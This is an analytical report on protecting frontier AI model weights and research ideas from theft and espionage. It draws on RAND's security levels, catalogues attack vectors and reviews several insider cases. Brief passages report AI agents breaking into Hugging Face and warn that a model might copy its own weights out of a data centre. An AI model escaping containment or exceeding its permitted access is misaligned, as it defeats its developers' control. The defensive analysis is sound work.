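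The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. Its commitments, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary, cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. In November, the administration had yet to explain how it would monitor compliance, according to Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*.

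Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could examine a model long before anyone decides whether to release it. Their value depends on which systems the company lets them see and whether they can report a problem without its permission.

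Employees may know things that a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report evidence of catastrophic danger to California's attorney general or federal authorities. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so a tester from an outside firm could risk more by speaking up than an employee would.

### Secrecy against spies and its cost to oversight

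Acharya and Delaney call for both stronger protection against theft and more outside scrutiny, which are hard to combine. To protect a model from spies, a company can let fewer people use it and divide the work so that each team sees only what it needs, though this also slows research. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could steal the model, but also the number who could notice that it behaves dangerously or that managers have left a failed test out of a report. Some problems may be visible only to someone who can see several teams' work.

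The case for restricting access is strong. Mythos reached an unauthorised group even though Anthropic had chosen which companies could use it. Officials can be careless too. Acharya and Delaney report that in July 2025 a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. They also point out that a state trying to reach the frontier needs the newest internal models, because a public model is already months old.

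OpenAI's mathematical work shows how useful many outside readers can be. Within two days of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after experts found a significant error, Infobae reported. OpenAI also published computer-checkable code for its Navier–Stokes proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the code did not match the proof in the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution.

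OpenAI has not yet released another claimed proof, in which it says its model solved part of the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof and want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians think such secrecy makes errors more likely. A proof is much easier to check than the safety of a model, so a small group of reviewers would probably miss more in a safety report.

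Defenders of secrecy can reply that oversight doesn't require publicity. A company could report in confidence to a few bodies whose staff have security clearance. These bodies would need to know what a model can do, how the company uses it and what has gone wrong, but they would not need the weights or the training methods. A spy who stole their files would learn how far the project had got without gaining the means to copy it. Acharya and Delaney similarly want the US government to require reports on companies' most capable internal models and their security plans, and suggest that CAISI's tests could begin earlier in development. In return, the government would share what it knows about foreign attackers.

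This reply is persuasive about what information to share, and SB 53's confidential summaries show that a legislature can write such a rule. But a cleared official who relies on a company's report learns only what the people who wrote it knew and chose to include. If compartments keep the company's safety staff from seeing a problem, the report won't mention it. Embedded evaluators could help if they had access to every compartment. Legal protection for anyone who works on the model, including contractors, could also help.

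The receiving body also needs enough skilled staff to understand the reports and enough independence to act on them. A US centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director would struggle to do this for five frontier companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted in September that, with so little federal regulation, the companies decide when to report worrying behaviour. The public can't easily tell whether confidential oversight is working, because the White House kept its own testing framework secret. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that members of Congress were already criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August. Publishing the reporting rules, the number of models tested and the number of incidents would let outsiders judge the system without helping a thief.

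## How hard is it to steal a model's weights?

An amateur hacker would probably fail to steal a frontier model's weights, but no developer has shown that it could stop a determined attempt by a leading intelligence service. Most discussion of the cases in between uses two scales from the RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), one for grading attackers and one for grading defences. The researchers based the scales on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists.

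### The attackers

The attacker scale measures operational capacity (OC), meaning the resources behind a single operation. The same country may therefore run operations at several levels.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur's attempt | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional's opportunistic attempt | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
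| OC3 | An attack by a crime syndicate or an insider | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | A standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | A top-priority operation by a leading cyber power | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Stealing a model's weights can cost much less than training the model. An OC4 operation would cost at most about an eighth of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year. Even the strongest states run only a handful of OC5 operations.

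The budgets also understate what states can do, because states already have many of the tools they would need. RAND cites press reports that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. It also cites the FBI's director, who implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, though he was speaking to the congressional committee that funds the bureau.

### The routes

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories.

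| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Uses a software flaw to run commands on the company's computers |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Logs in as someone else |
| Weak access control | 4 | Breaks the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a misconfigured system or a less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks machine-learning software, or copies a model through its answers |
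| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, or reaches computers with no internet connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Enters a site, by stealth or by force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attacks through a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants people |

The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 on how likely each level of attacker was to succeed with it against a company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if it didn't reach them, so the scores are not probabilities of theft. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight.

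The experts differed little on ordinary hacking and far more on physical attacks, suppliers and spies. They also disagreed more about states than about criminals, perhaps because they had seen different evidence. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Strong protection in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Copies of a model may exist at the training site, on research systems, on the servers that customers use and sometimes on a customer's own machines. A thief needs only one poorly guarded copy. The study mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. If a developer's own government is willing to use its intelligence services against domestic companies, the weights are much harder to protect.

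### Why a large file is harder to steal

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 22 hours over a connection that carries 100 million bits a second (100 Mbit/s), and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s. The table also includes a model ten times as large, which is one outside guess at the size of Claude Mythos.

| Outgoing data rate | 1 TB | 10 TB |
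|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Mbit/s | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 2.5 years |

A developer can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. This gives the security team more time to notice the theft, and if the copying takes months, the model may be outdated by the time the thief has all of it. For the higher levels of security, RAND recommends building the limit into hardware so that an intruder who controls the software cannot remove it.

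Some of the experts thought this measure extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. The size of the service probably matters. A token of text is about four bytes, so 1 Mbit/s carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough to send about 300 people 100 tokens a second each. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 3,200 Mbit/s, and at that rate an intruder could copy out 1 TB in 42 minutes. A large provider would have to set separate limits for small groups of machines and keep an intruder in one group from reaching the others.

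A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out of the building, since 10 TB fits on one ordinary hard disk. RAND's stricter levels therefore include searches for unauthorised devices and a ban on bringing devices near the servers. Algorithmic insights are small enough to steal despite these measures.

### Other defences

RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) match the five levels of attacker. A system at SL3, for example, would probably stop an OC3 operation. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. From SL3 up, RAND also asks for a minimum number of independent layers of protection.

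| Level | Main additions | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Login with a second proof of identity; regular software updates; limits on access to sensitive files | None specified |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers; encryption; monitoring of all copies; outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Few central copies; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; an insider threat programme | 2 |
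| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of the weights while in use | 4 |
| SL5 | Storage on a completely separate network; only the most reliable suppliers; supervised access for everyone | 8 |

Layers of security help because an attacker has to get through all of them. If each layer stopped half of all attempts, two independent layers would let through a quarter, four about 6%, and eight about 0.4%. These figures are too optimistic because real layers often share weaknesses, such as an administrator with the keys to several.

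Most staff who work with a model need its answers but never need to read the weights file. At SL3, the software therefore offers only simple, monitored ways to use the weights. This may also ease a dispute among the experts about how many people should have access. Some said a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

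Encryption normally protects a model's weights only in storage or in transit, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the chip, which receives the key only after the chip proves which software it is running. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine should still be unable to read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not ready for everyday use.

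They disagreed on what it takes to stop a state. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL5 is therefore defined cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

### Why SL5 needs help from the state

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Companies would also need protection equal to what the US government requires for its most secret information, and suppliers they could trust for every important part. RAND expected them to need help from the national security community, which knows more about how states attack and has long experience of vetting people.

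However, government methods may not suit AI companies. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working on SL5, says US security clearances are too slow for the industry. Many of the companies' engineers are foreign citizens, and few want to move to remote data centres. She also thinks strict compartmentalisation would slow research too much. She wants the government to adapt its existing methods and develop new ones where those do not fit.

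Her group, the SL5 Task Force, aimed in May 2025 to make SL5 available to American developers within three years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it works with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip providers and national security leaders. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. They argue that AI developers need rules that are made for their work, protect productivity and can change with the technology.

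RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) goes further and presents an SL5 design that it says developers could build with existing technology. The design divides the data centre into separate parts and connects them with devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as specified. The centre would have limited connections and fixed software, which might be acceptable for running a finished model. Researchers who train new models change their software constantly, so they would need a different solution.

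The US standards agency, NIST, is working on the same problem but starting at a lower level. Its July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), examines threats and gaps in protection and gives basic recommendations. The draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to a law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda of a NIST (2026) workshop the same month included talks on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI.

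All of these are plans and documents, and the buildings still need funding. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends government funding for neglected research, such as protecting chips from attacks that exploit physical signals. It also suggests that governments could make a security standard a condition of buying or exporting AI systems, which would give companies a commercial reason to meet it.

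### How secure are the developers now?

Developers publish little that outsiders could use to place them on the scale. One of the newest statements, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes training frontier models on clusters with no live internet access and having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out. OpenAI introduced these measures to contain its own models, after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The measures should also make it harder to take weights out of a training cluster. But OpenAI gives no security level, and it can't isolate the servers that run its released models in the same way, because customers have to be able to reach them.

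Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. She based this on her dealings with the companies and stressed that none of it was public. Even SL2 may have been too high an estimate for some developers, since she also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops, and RAND's SL2 requires developers to keep them only on servers.

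Two other assessments date from April 2025. The consultancy Gladstone AI judged American AI data centres to be vulnerable to Chinese espionage, in a report that relied heavily on interviews outsiders cannot check. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, the fictional leading developer is at about SL2 in late 2025, and China steals the weights of its best model in February 2027. That date is still in the future, and the scenario is evidence only of what the forecasters thought likely. Its security level is close to Thiergart's estimate, but she mentions *AI 2027* in her talk, so the two are not fully independent.

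All three are more than a year old, and security can improve quickly. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an earlier talk, describes how Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people to a few dozen in about two years.

The 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic are more direct evidence. Small teams of well-intentioned researchers got past some of both companies' outer defences. The intruders at Anthropic used flaws in other companies' products, according to *AI #192*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter. None of the teams claimed to have reached any weights. The weights may be better protected, but the researchers also had good reason to stop before trying.

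The estimates and the break-ins suggest that the leading developers can probably stop most opportunistic thieves and some criminal groups, but give little reason to think that any developer could stop an OC5 operation.

### What the lack of known thefts can show

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably two. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023 after Meta shared it with approved researchers. The second was a Mistral model, which leaked in January 2024 through an employee of one of Mistral's customers. In both cases, the weights leaked through people outside the company who had legitimate access. An intruder also broke into OpenAI in 2023 but, according to the company, reached only staff chat.

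On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access the companies' model weights, and for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately comment, and none appears to have replied publicly since. Full answers would reveal any thefts the companies have kept quiet, but would leave out any they never noticed.

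The public learns of a theft only if the company detects it, realises that weights were taken, and then either discloses the theft or someone leaks it. If each of these three steps had an even chance, the public would hear of one theft in eight. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a state had stolen a frontier model should then lower that estimate only to about 47% after hearing of no theft. If four thefts in five became public, they should lower it to about 17%.

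The rate of disclosure is unknown, but it is probably low for state operations. RAND notes that most well-resourced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches, despite having far more experience of security than AI companies. A thief could also run a stolen model without giving outsiders any sign of it.

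US agencies say Chinese companies have distilled models on a large scale. This is weak evidence that weights have not been stolen, since a company that had a model's weights would have less need to copy the model through its answers. But an intelligence service might keep a stolen model for its own use, and a company with the weights of an older model might still distil the newest ones.

### How AI changes attack and defence

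RAND's scale measures attackers by people and money, and AI lets the same people and money achieve more. In May 2025, Thiergart called the discovery of a single unknown flaw in Linux with OpenAI's o3 model a milestone. By October 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #190*, a group had used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 reward for reporting it.

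The Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's AI in a widespread espionage campaign. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack to rely largely on AI.

Better attack tools may make the 2024 security levels too weak. RAND placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it was meant to stop. If AI lets a criminal group carry out attacks that once required a state, some SL4 measures belong at SL3. A developer could then fall to a lower level even though its defences hadn't changed.

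Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and frontier developers have the strongest models months before most attackers do. Each repair may also remove a secret flaw that a state was saving. But someone has to install the repairs. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026 and cites a report that emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert thinks the strain is a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to fix the internet's software.

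Developers also give AI agents access to their code and computers. Thiergart recommends treating these agents as a new kind of insider threat, since a model that acts against its developer's wishes might try to copy its own weights out of the data centre.

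## Why are research ideas harder to protect than weights?

A frontier model's weights are one very large file that most staff never need to open, while a research idea may fit in a few sentences, and the people who use it remember it. If a limit on network speed made a terabyte of weights take 93 days to steal, a page of text describing a new training method would still take only about a fortieth of a second to send. An employee who remembers the page could also pass it on without using the network.

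Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's work on weights to cover these algorithmic insights. They kept RAND's five grades of attacker and defined five matching insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). A company needs this protection in addition to securing its weights, which can themselves reveal some of its methods.

### What makes an insight hard to keep secret

The size of an insight matters because one person can memorise a short idea, whereas a thief has to copy the files of a large training system. Access is the number of people who need the insight for their work. A small team can keep some secrets to itself, but many techniques have to be shared with engineers across the company. The medium is the form the insight takes, such as code, a slide, a chat message or someone's memory, and it determines which methods of spying could work. Observability is how much outsiders can infer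 from the finished product, such as from a model's answers or speed.

A research idea often exists in several places at once. A training recipe, for example, may be in the code, in an internal document and in the minds of the people who wrote it. A company that secures only the code can still lose the recipe through the other two.

How much a thief would want the insight also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the insight works on other models, chips or tasks. Shelf life, which may be weeks or years, is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it independently.

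Even the most valuable insights can be hard to protect. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is a compact idea, and workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an insight of this kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers also noted that it is important to know what does not work. A competitor who learns that an approach failed can avoid paying to try it, and an employee can pass on that fact in one sentence.

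### What an insight is worth

RAND did not estimate what particular insights are worth. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. A developer one year behind on methods might therefore need about 1.8 times as much compute as the leader if the halving time is 14 months, or 5.3 times as much if it is 5 months.

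Even this range is a rough guide to what secrecy protects, because the data end in 2023, before reasoning models, and include many publicly available ideas, such as the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. If leading developers now publish less, secret insights may account for more of the progress than they did then.

An insight can also save money. Anthropic was projected to spend $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025, so a trick that cut this by 10% would have saved it about $410 million that year. A thief with a tenth of Anthropic's budget would save only a tenth as much, so the largest developers gain the most from stolen methods.

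A stolen method may also partly make up for a shortage of chips. To show what good methods can do, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek competed with leading American models on several benchmarks using roughly a tenth of the compute and budget. The real saving was probably smaller, because the published costs were incomplete.

### How insights get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors. Only ten belong to the four categories of ordinary computer intrusion. Nine involve surveillance or unusual access to networks, nine involve physical access, and seven involve people, for example through bribery or a planted job applicant. Five exploit AI software, and four exploit suppliers.

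The researchers took 38 of these vectors from the study of weights and added six, mainly because people can communicate an insight in ways that don't work for a weights file.

| New vector | How the insight gets out |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | Someone draws it out of an employee in conversation |
| Former employees | Someone who has left the company uses it or passes it on |
| Shoulder surfing | Someone reads it on an employee's screen |
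| Internal surveillance | A hidden microphone or camera records it inside the building |
| External surveillance | Someone watches or listens from outside |
| Data poisoning | An attacker plants training data that later makes a model reveal it |

Workshop participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which means obtaining secrets through people, including employees who accidentally say too much at a conference or party. They also judged that even an amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and weaknesses in open-source software. These attacks succeed mostly because of the defender's mistakes.

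Internal AI tools create another risk because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show employees details of projects they don't have permission to see.

The rankings come from only twenty experts, ten who attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who completed worksheets separately. The researchers also held eight individual interviews. Four of the participants were security engineers, four were security leaders and three specialised in human intelligence attacks. Only one was an AI researcher, so the group may have been better at judging how spies work than how much a short conversation can reveal about a training method. The participants also rated how feasible each attack was rather than how often it happens.

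### Linwei Ding and Google

US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. According to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

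While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, one of his company's documents said the company needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors also alleged that he had an intern use his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China.

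Lawyers for the former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents he took, and that nobody had shown he used them commercially. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites earlier Reuters reporting that he took about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

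The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, but the judge threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge ruled that prosecutors had not proved that, during the months when he copied the files, Ding knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did not apply to a government talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023.

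The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison, more than the guideline range of zero to six months. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions don't require the proof that a criminal court does, so they don't reverse the judge's finding. The case is strong evidence that an insider can take valuable know-how over many months, but it does little to show that the Chinese state directed Ding.

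### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, faces up to five years in prison on a single charge of illegal recording. He had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, according to The National's *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'* (2026), and the company fired him on the day of his arrest.

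Investigators say that former OpenAI engineer Alfozan put a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an OpenAI room on 28 September, and they have security footage of him apparently looking behind the television. Executives used the room for internal meetings and to brief government officials. Investigators also say they found photographs on an iPhone of another recording device and of television panels in other OpenAI rooms, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which summarises a Fortune report.

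The evidence of a Saudi connection comes mainly from a prosecution memo described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). A member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and he replied that he would stay at OpenAI until his shares vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. After his arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly paid for his family's flight out of the United States.

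The memo leaves open whether he wanted to advance his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both. The public evidence shows contact with powerful Saudis and a job offer, but not that anyone in the Saudi government asked for a recording. His lawyers say he was applying for US citizenship and had an interview scheduled for November. On 19 October a judge ordered him to remain in custody as a flight risk, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The case had not yet gone to a grand jury.

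OpenAI says it has seen no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement covers files, but not what people said in the room. If a recorder captured a discussion of a new method or a release plan, the theft would not appear in OpenAI's computer logs.

### Engineers who change employers

When employees leave a company, they can legally take much of its knowledge with them. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. An engineer may use general skills in a new job but may not take trade secrets, and the two are hard to separate when the secret is a few sentences the engineer remembers.

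Companies therefore tend to sue over files, because taking them leaves a record. xAI's suit against the engineer who went to OpenAI, mentioned in the Wall Street Journal story in Mint, is one such civil claim, with no suggestion that a foreign state was involved. The company suing has to show only that its account is more likely than not, whereas the prosecutors in Ding's case had to prove theirs beyond reasonable doubt. Even proof that an engineer took files would not show that the new employer used them.

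### Palantir and Nvidia

Two cases from autumn 2026 involve companies that supply AI software and chips rather than frontier models. In the first, a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian, for acting as a foreign agent, interstate stalking and using false identity documents. A person familiar with the investigation identified the target as the software company Palantir, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. Prosecutors say the motive was the company's help for Ukraine.

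The FBI alleges that D'iu photographed employees' laptop screens in a café near Palantir's office in Palo Alto and sent the pictures to his handlers. The handlers allegedly also told him to leave a laptop near the office so they could connect to it remotely and try to collect data from people nearby. According to Defence24's *Palantir targeted by Russian intelligence*, the FBI's statement does not make clear whether they obtained any data. One person familiar with the company's thinking said the attempt failed. If the allegations are true, this was a state operation that used shoulder surfing, one of the six vectors RAND added.

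The Nvidia case is much less certain. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang, a businesswoman said to have had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). He resigned on 12 November, but the company did not attribute his resignation to its investigation into the matter. Nvidia's board saw no reason to believe that anyone had compromised confidential information, according to Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*.

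The US attorney general said the same day that his department had not decided whether she was a spy, and officials reportedly disagreed about the strength of the evidence, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*, a summary of press reports. China denies the allegation.

These cases confirm that human routes are a real danger, but they can't show which route leaks the most. Ding left upload records and Alfozan allegedly left a device, but an engineer who described a training method to a friend over dinner would leave no evidence for a prosecutor to use.

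### The claim that spies are already inside

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, puts the probability that there are Chinese spies inside the leading AI companies at 90%. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, has criticised the claim, and no published evidence lets outsiders check it.

The figure is less extreme than it sounds if it means the chance that at least one spy works at one of these companies. Suppose that they have 10,000 employees with access to something worth stealing, and that each has an independent 1-in-4,300 chance of being a spy. The chance of at least one is then:

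1 − (1 − 1/4,300)^10,000 ≈ 90%

If the chance for each employee were 1 in 40,000, the answer would fall to about 22%. No public data show which rate is closer to the truth. Coxon may have heard things at Anthropic that outsiders have not, but a researcher would not normally see a company's counterintelligence files. Ding's case does not settle the question either, because the court found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government.

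China has obvious reasons to recruit people at these companies, and it would be surprising if it had never succeeded. But 90% is at best an informed guess. Even if the figure is right, a single spy who works on billing software may learn little about how the company trains its models.

### Compartments and their price

Compartments limit what any one spy can learn by letting each team see only what it needs. Suppose each person who knows an insight has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 people know it, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%, but if only 50 know it, the chance is about 5%.

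The experts in the RAND study strongly agreed that protecting insights depends on compartmentalizing them. The table shows how this and other measures become stricter at each level, and what they cost.

| Level | Main additions for insights | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that watches important devices for intruders | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
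| ISL3 | Formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; shielded rooms; travel rules; reporting of relationships | Changes how the company operates |
| ISL5 | Isolated sites; government-style clearance; no remote work; nobody in two of the top compartments | Severe |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier developers may already have most of the measures for the first two levels and could probably begin on the third now. The highest level might include living quarters on site. At ISL4, a company might also give different people slightly different false information, so that a leaked version would point to its source.

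Compartments are especially awkward for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A team improving the training data may need to know how another team has changed the model's design. Two teams may also run the same failed experiment because neither can read the other's notes.

If protecting research ideas slowed a developer's research by 25%, the developer would lose about three months of progress in a year. From a competitive point of view, this would be worthwhile only if it prevented leaks that would have shortened the developer's lead by more than three months. Neither the slowdown nor the lead lost to leaks is known for any real company. A company may reasonably protect its weights strictly and its research ideas less strictly, because restrictions on weights interfere less with daily work.

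The experts disagreed mostly about this trade-off, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong measures had serious drawbacks. They also disagreed about shielded rooms and soundproofing. Most of those from the intelligence world thought such measures were essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

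### What companies and the government are doing

The companies have begun to build their own counterintelligence departments. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. According to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times investigation, parts of OpenAI's offices are behind turnstiles and in "tented spaces". Meta's superintelligence team has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

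Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. It also says it vets employees strictly and restricts their access. Such monitoring might have revealed Ding's uploads sooner, but it can also discourage employees from reporting dangers to outsiders.

OpenAI teaches its staff to expect spies to approach them in everyday life. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. The company tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards after meetings, according to the same story in Mint. In some sessions, it also warns them about agents who offer sex or romance. These habits take little effort and guard against the casual leaks that technical controls cannot stop.

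The US government has also taken up the problem in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. The memorandum mostly tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the memorandum also revoked some Biden administration restrictions.

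Closer ties could give companies access to warnings about foreign operations and help with vetting, which RAND thinks they may need at the two highest levels. But a memorandum of this kind directs federal agencies, and doesn't by itself determine whom a private company may hire or how it divides up its research.

### Should companies vet staff by nationality?

Several officials in the Trump administration think AI companies weaken their security by employing Chinese nationals, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. The main argument for treating nationality as a risk is that a government can threaten an employee's relatives at home or offer the employee a prestigious job there. China's National Intelligence Law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors could pressure people after they join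 the company. The US government normally requires citizenship for a security clearance, and supporters of this view can argue that companies with similarly important secrets should be equally careful.

However, nationality is a crude test. Imagine a company with 10,000 employees, 1,500 of them from a rival state. Three of those 1,500 are spies, as is one of the other 8,500. Excluding all 1,500 would remove three of the four spies, but also 499 innocent employees for each spy. The rival state could then focus on recruiting people who pass the test. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen and former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia.

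Rules based on legal status might not have stopped Ding or Alfozan. Both were U.S. permanent residents, whom export controls on technology generally treat like citizens. Alfozan had also lived in the country for about 15 years. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells tools for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal that companies often check who someone is and then trust them, so they can miss a threat that develops later.

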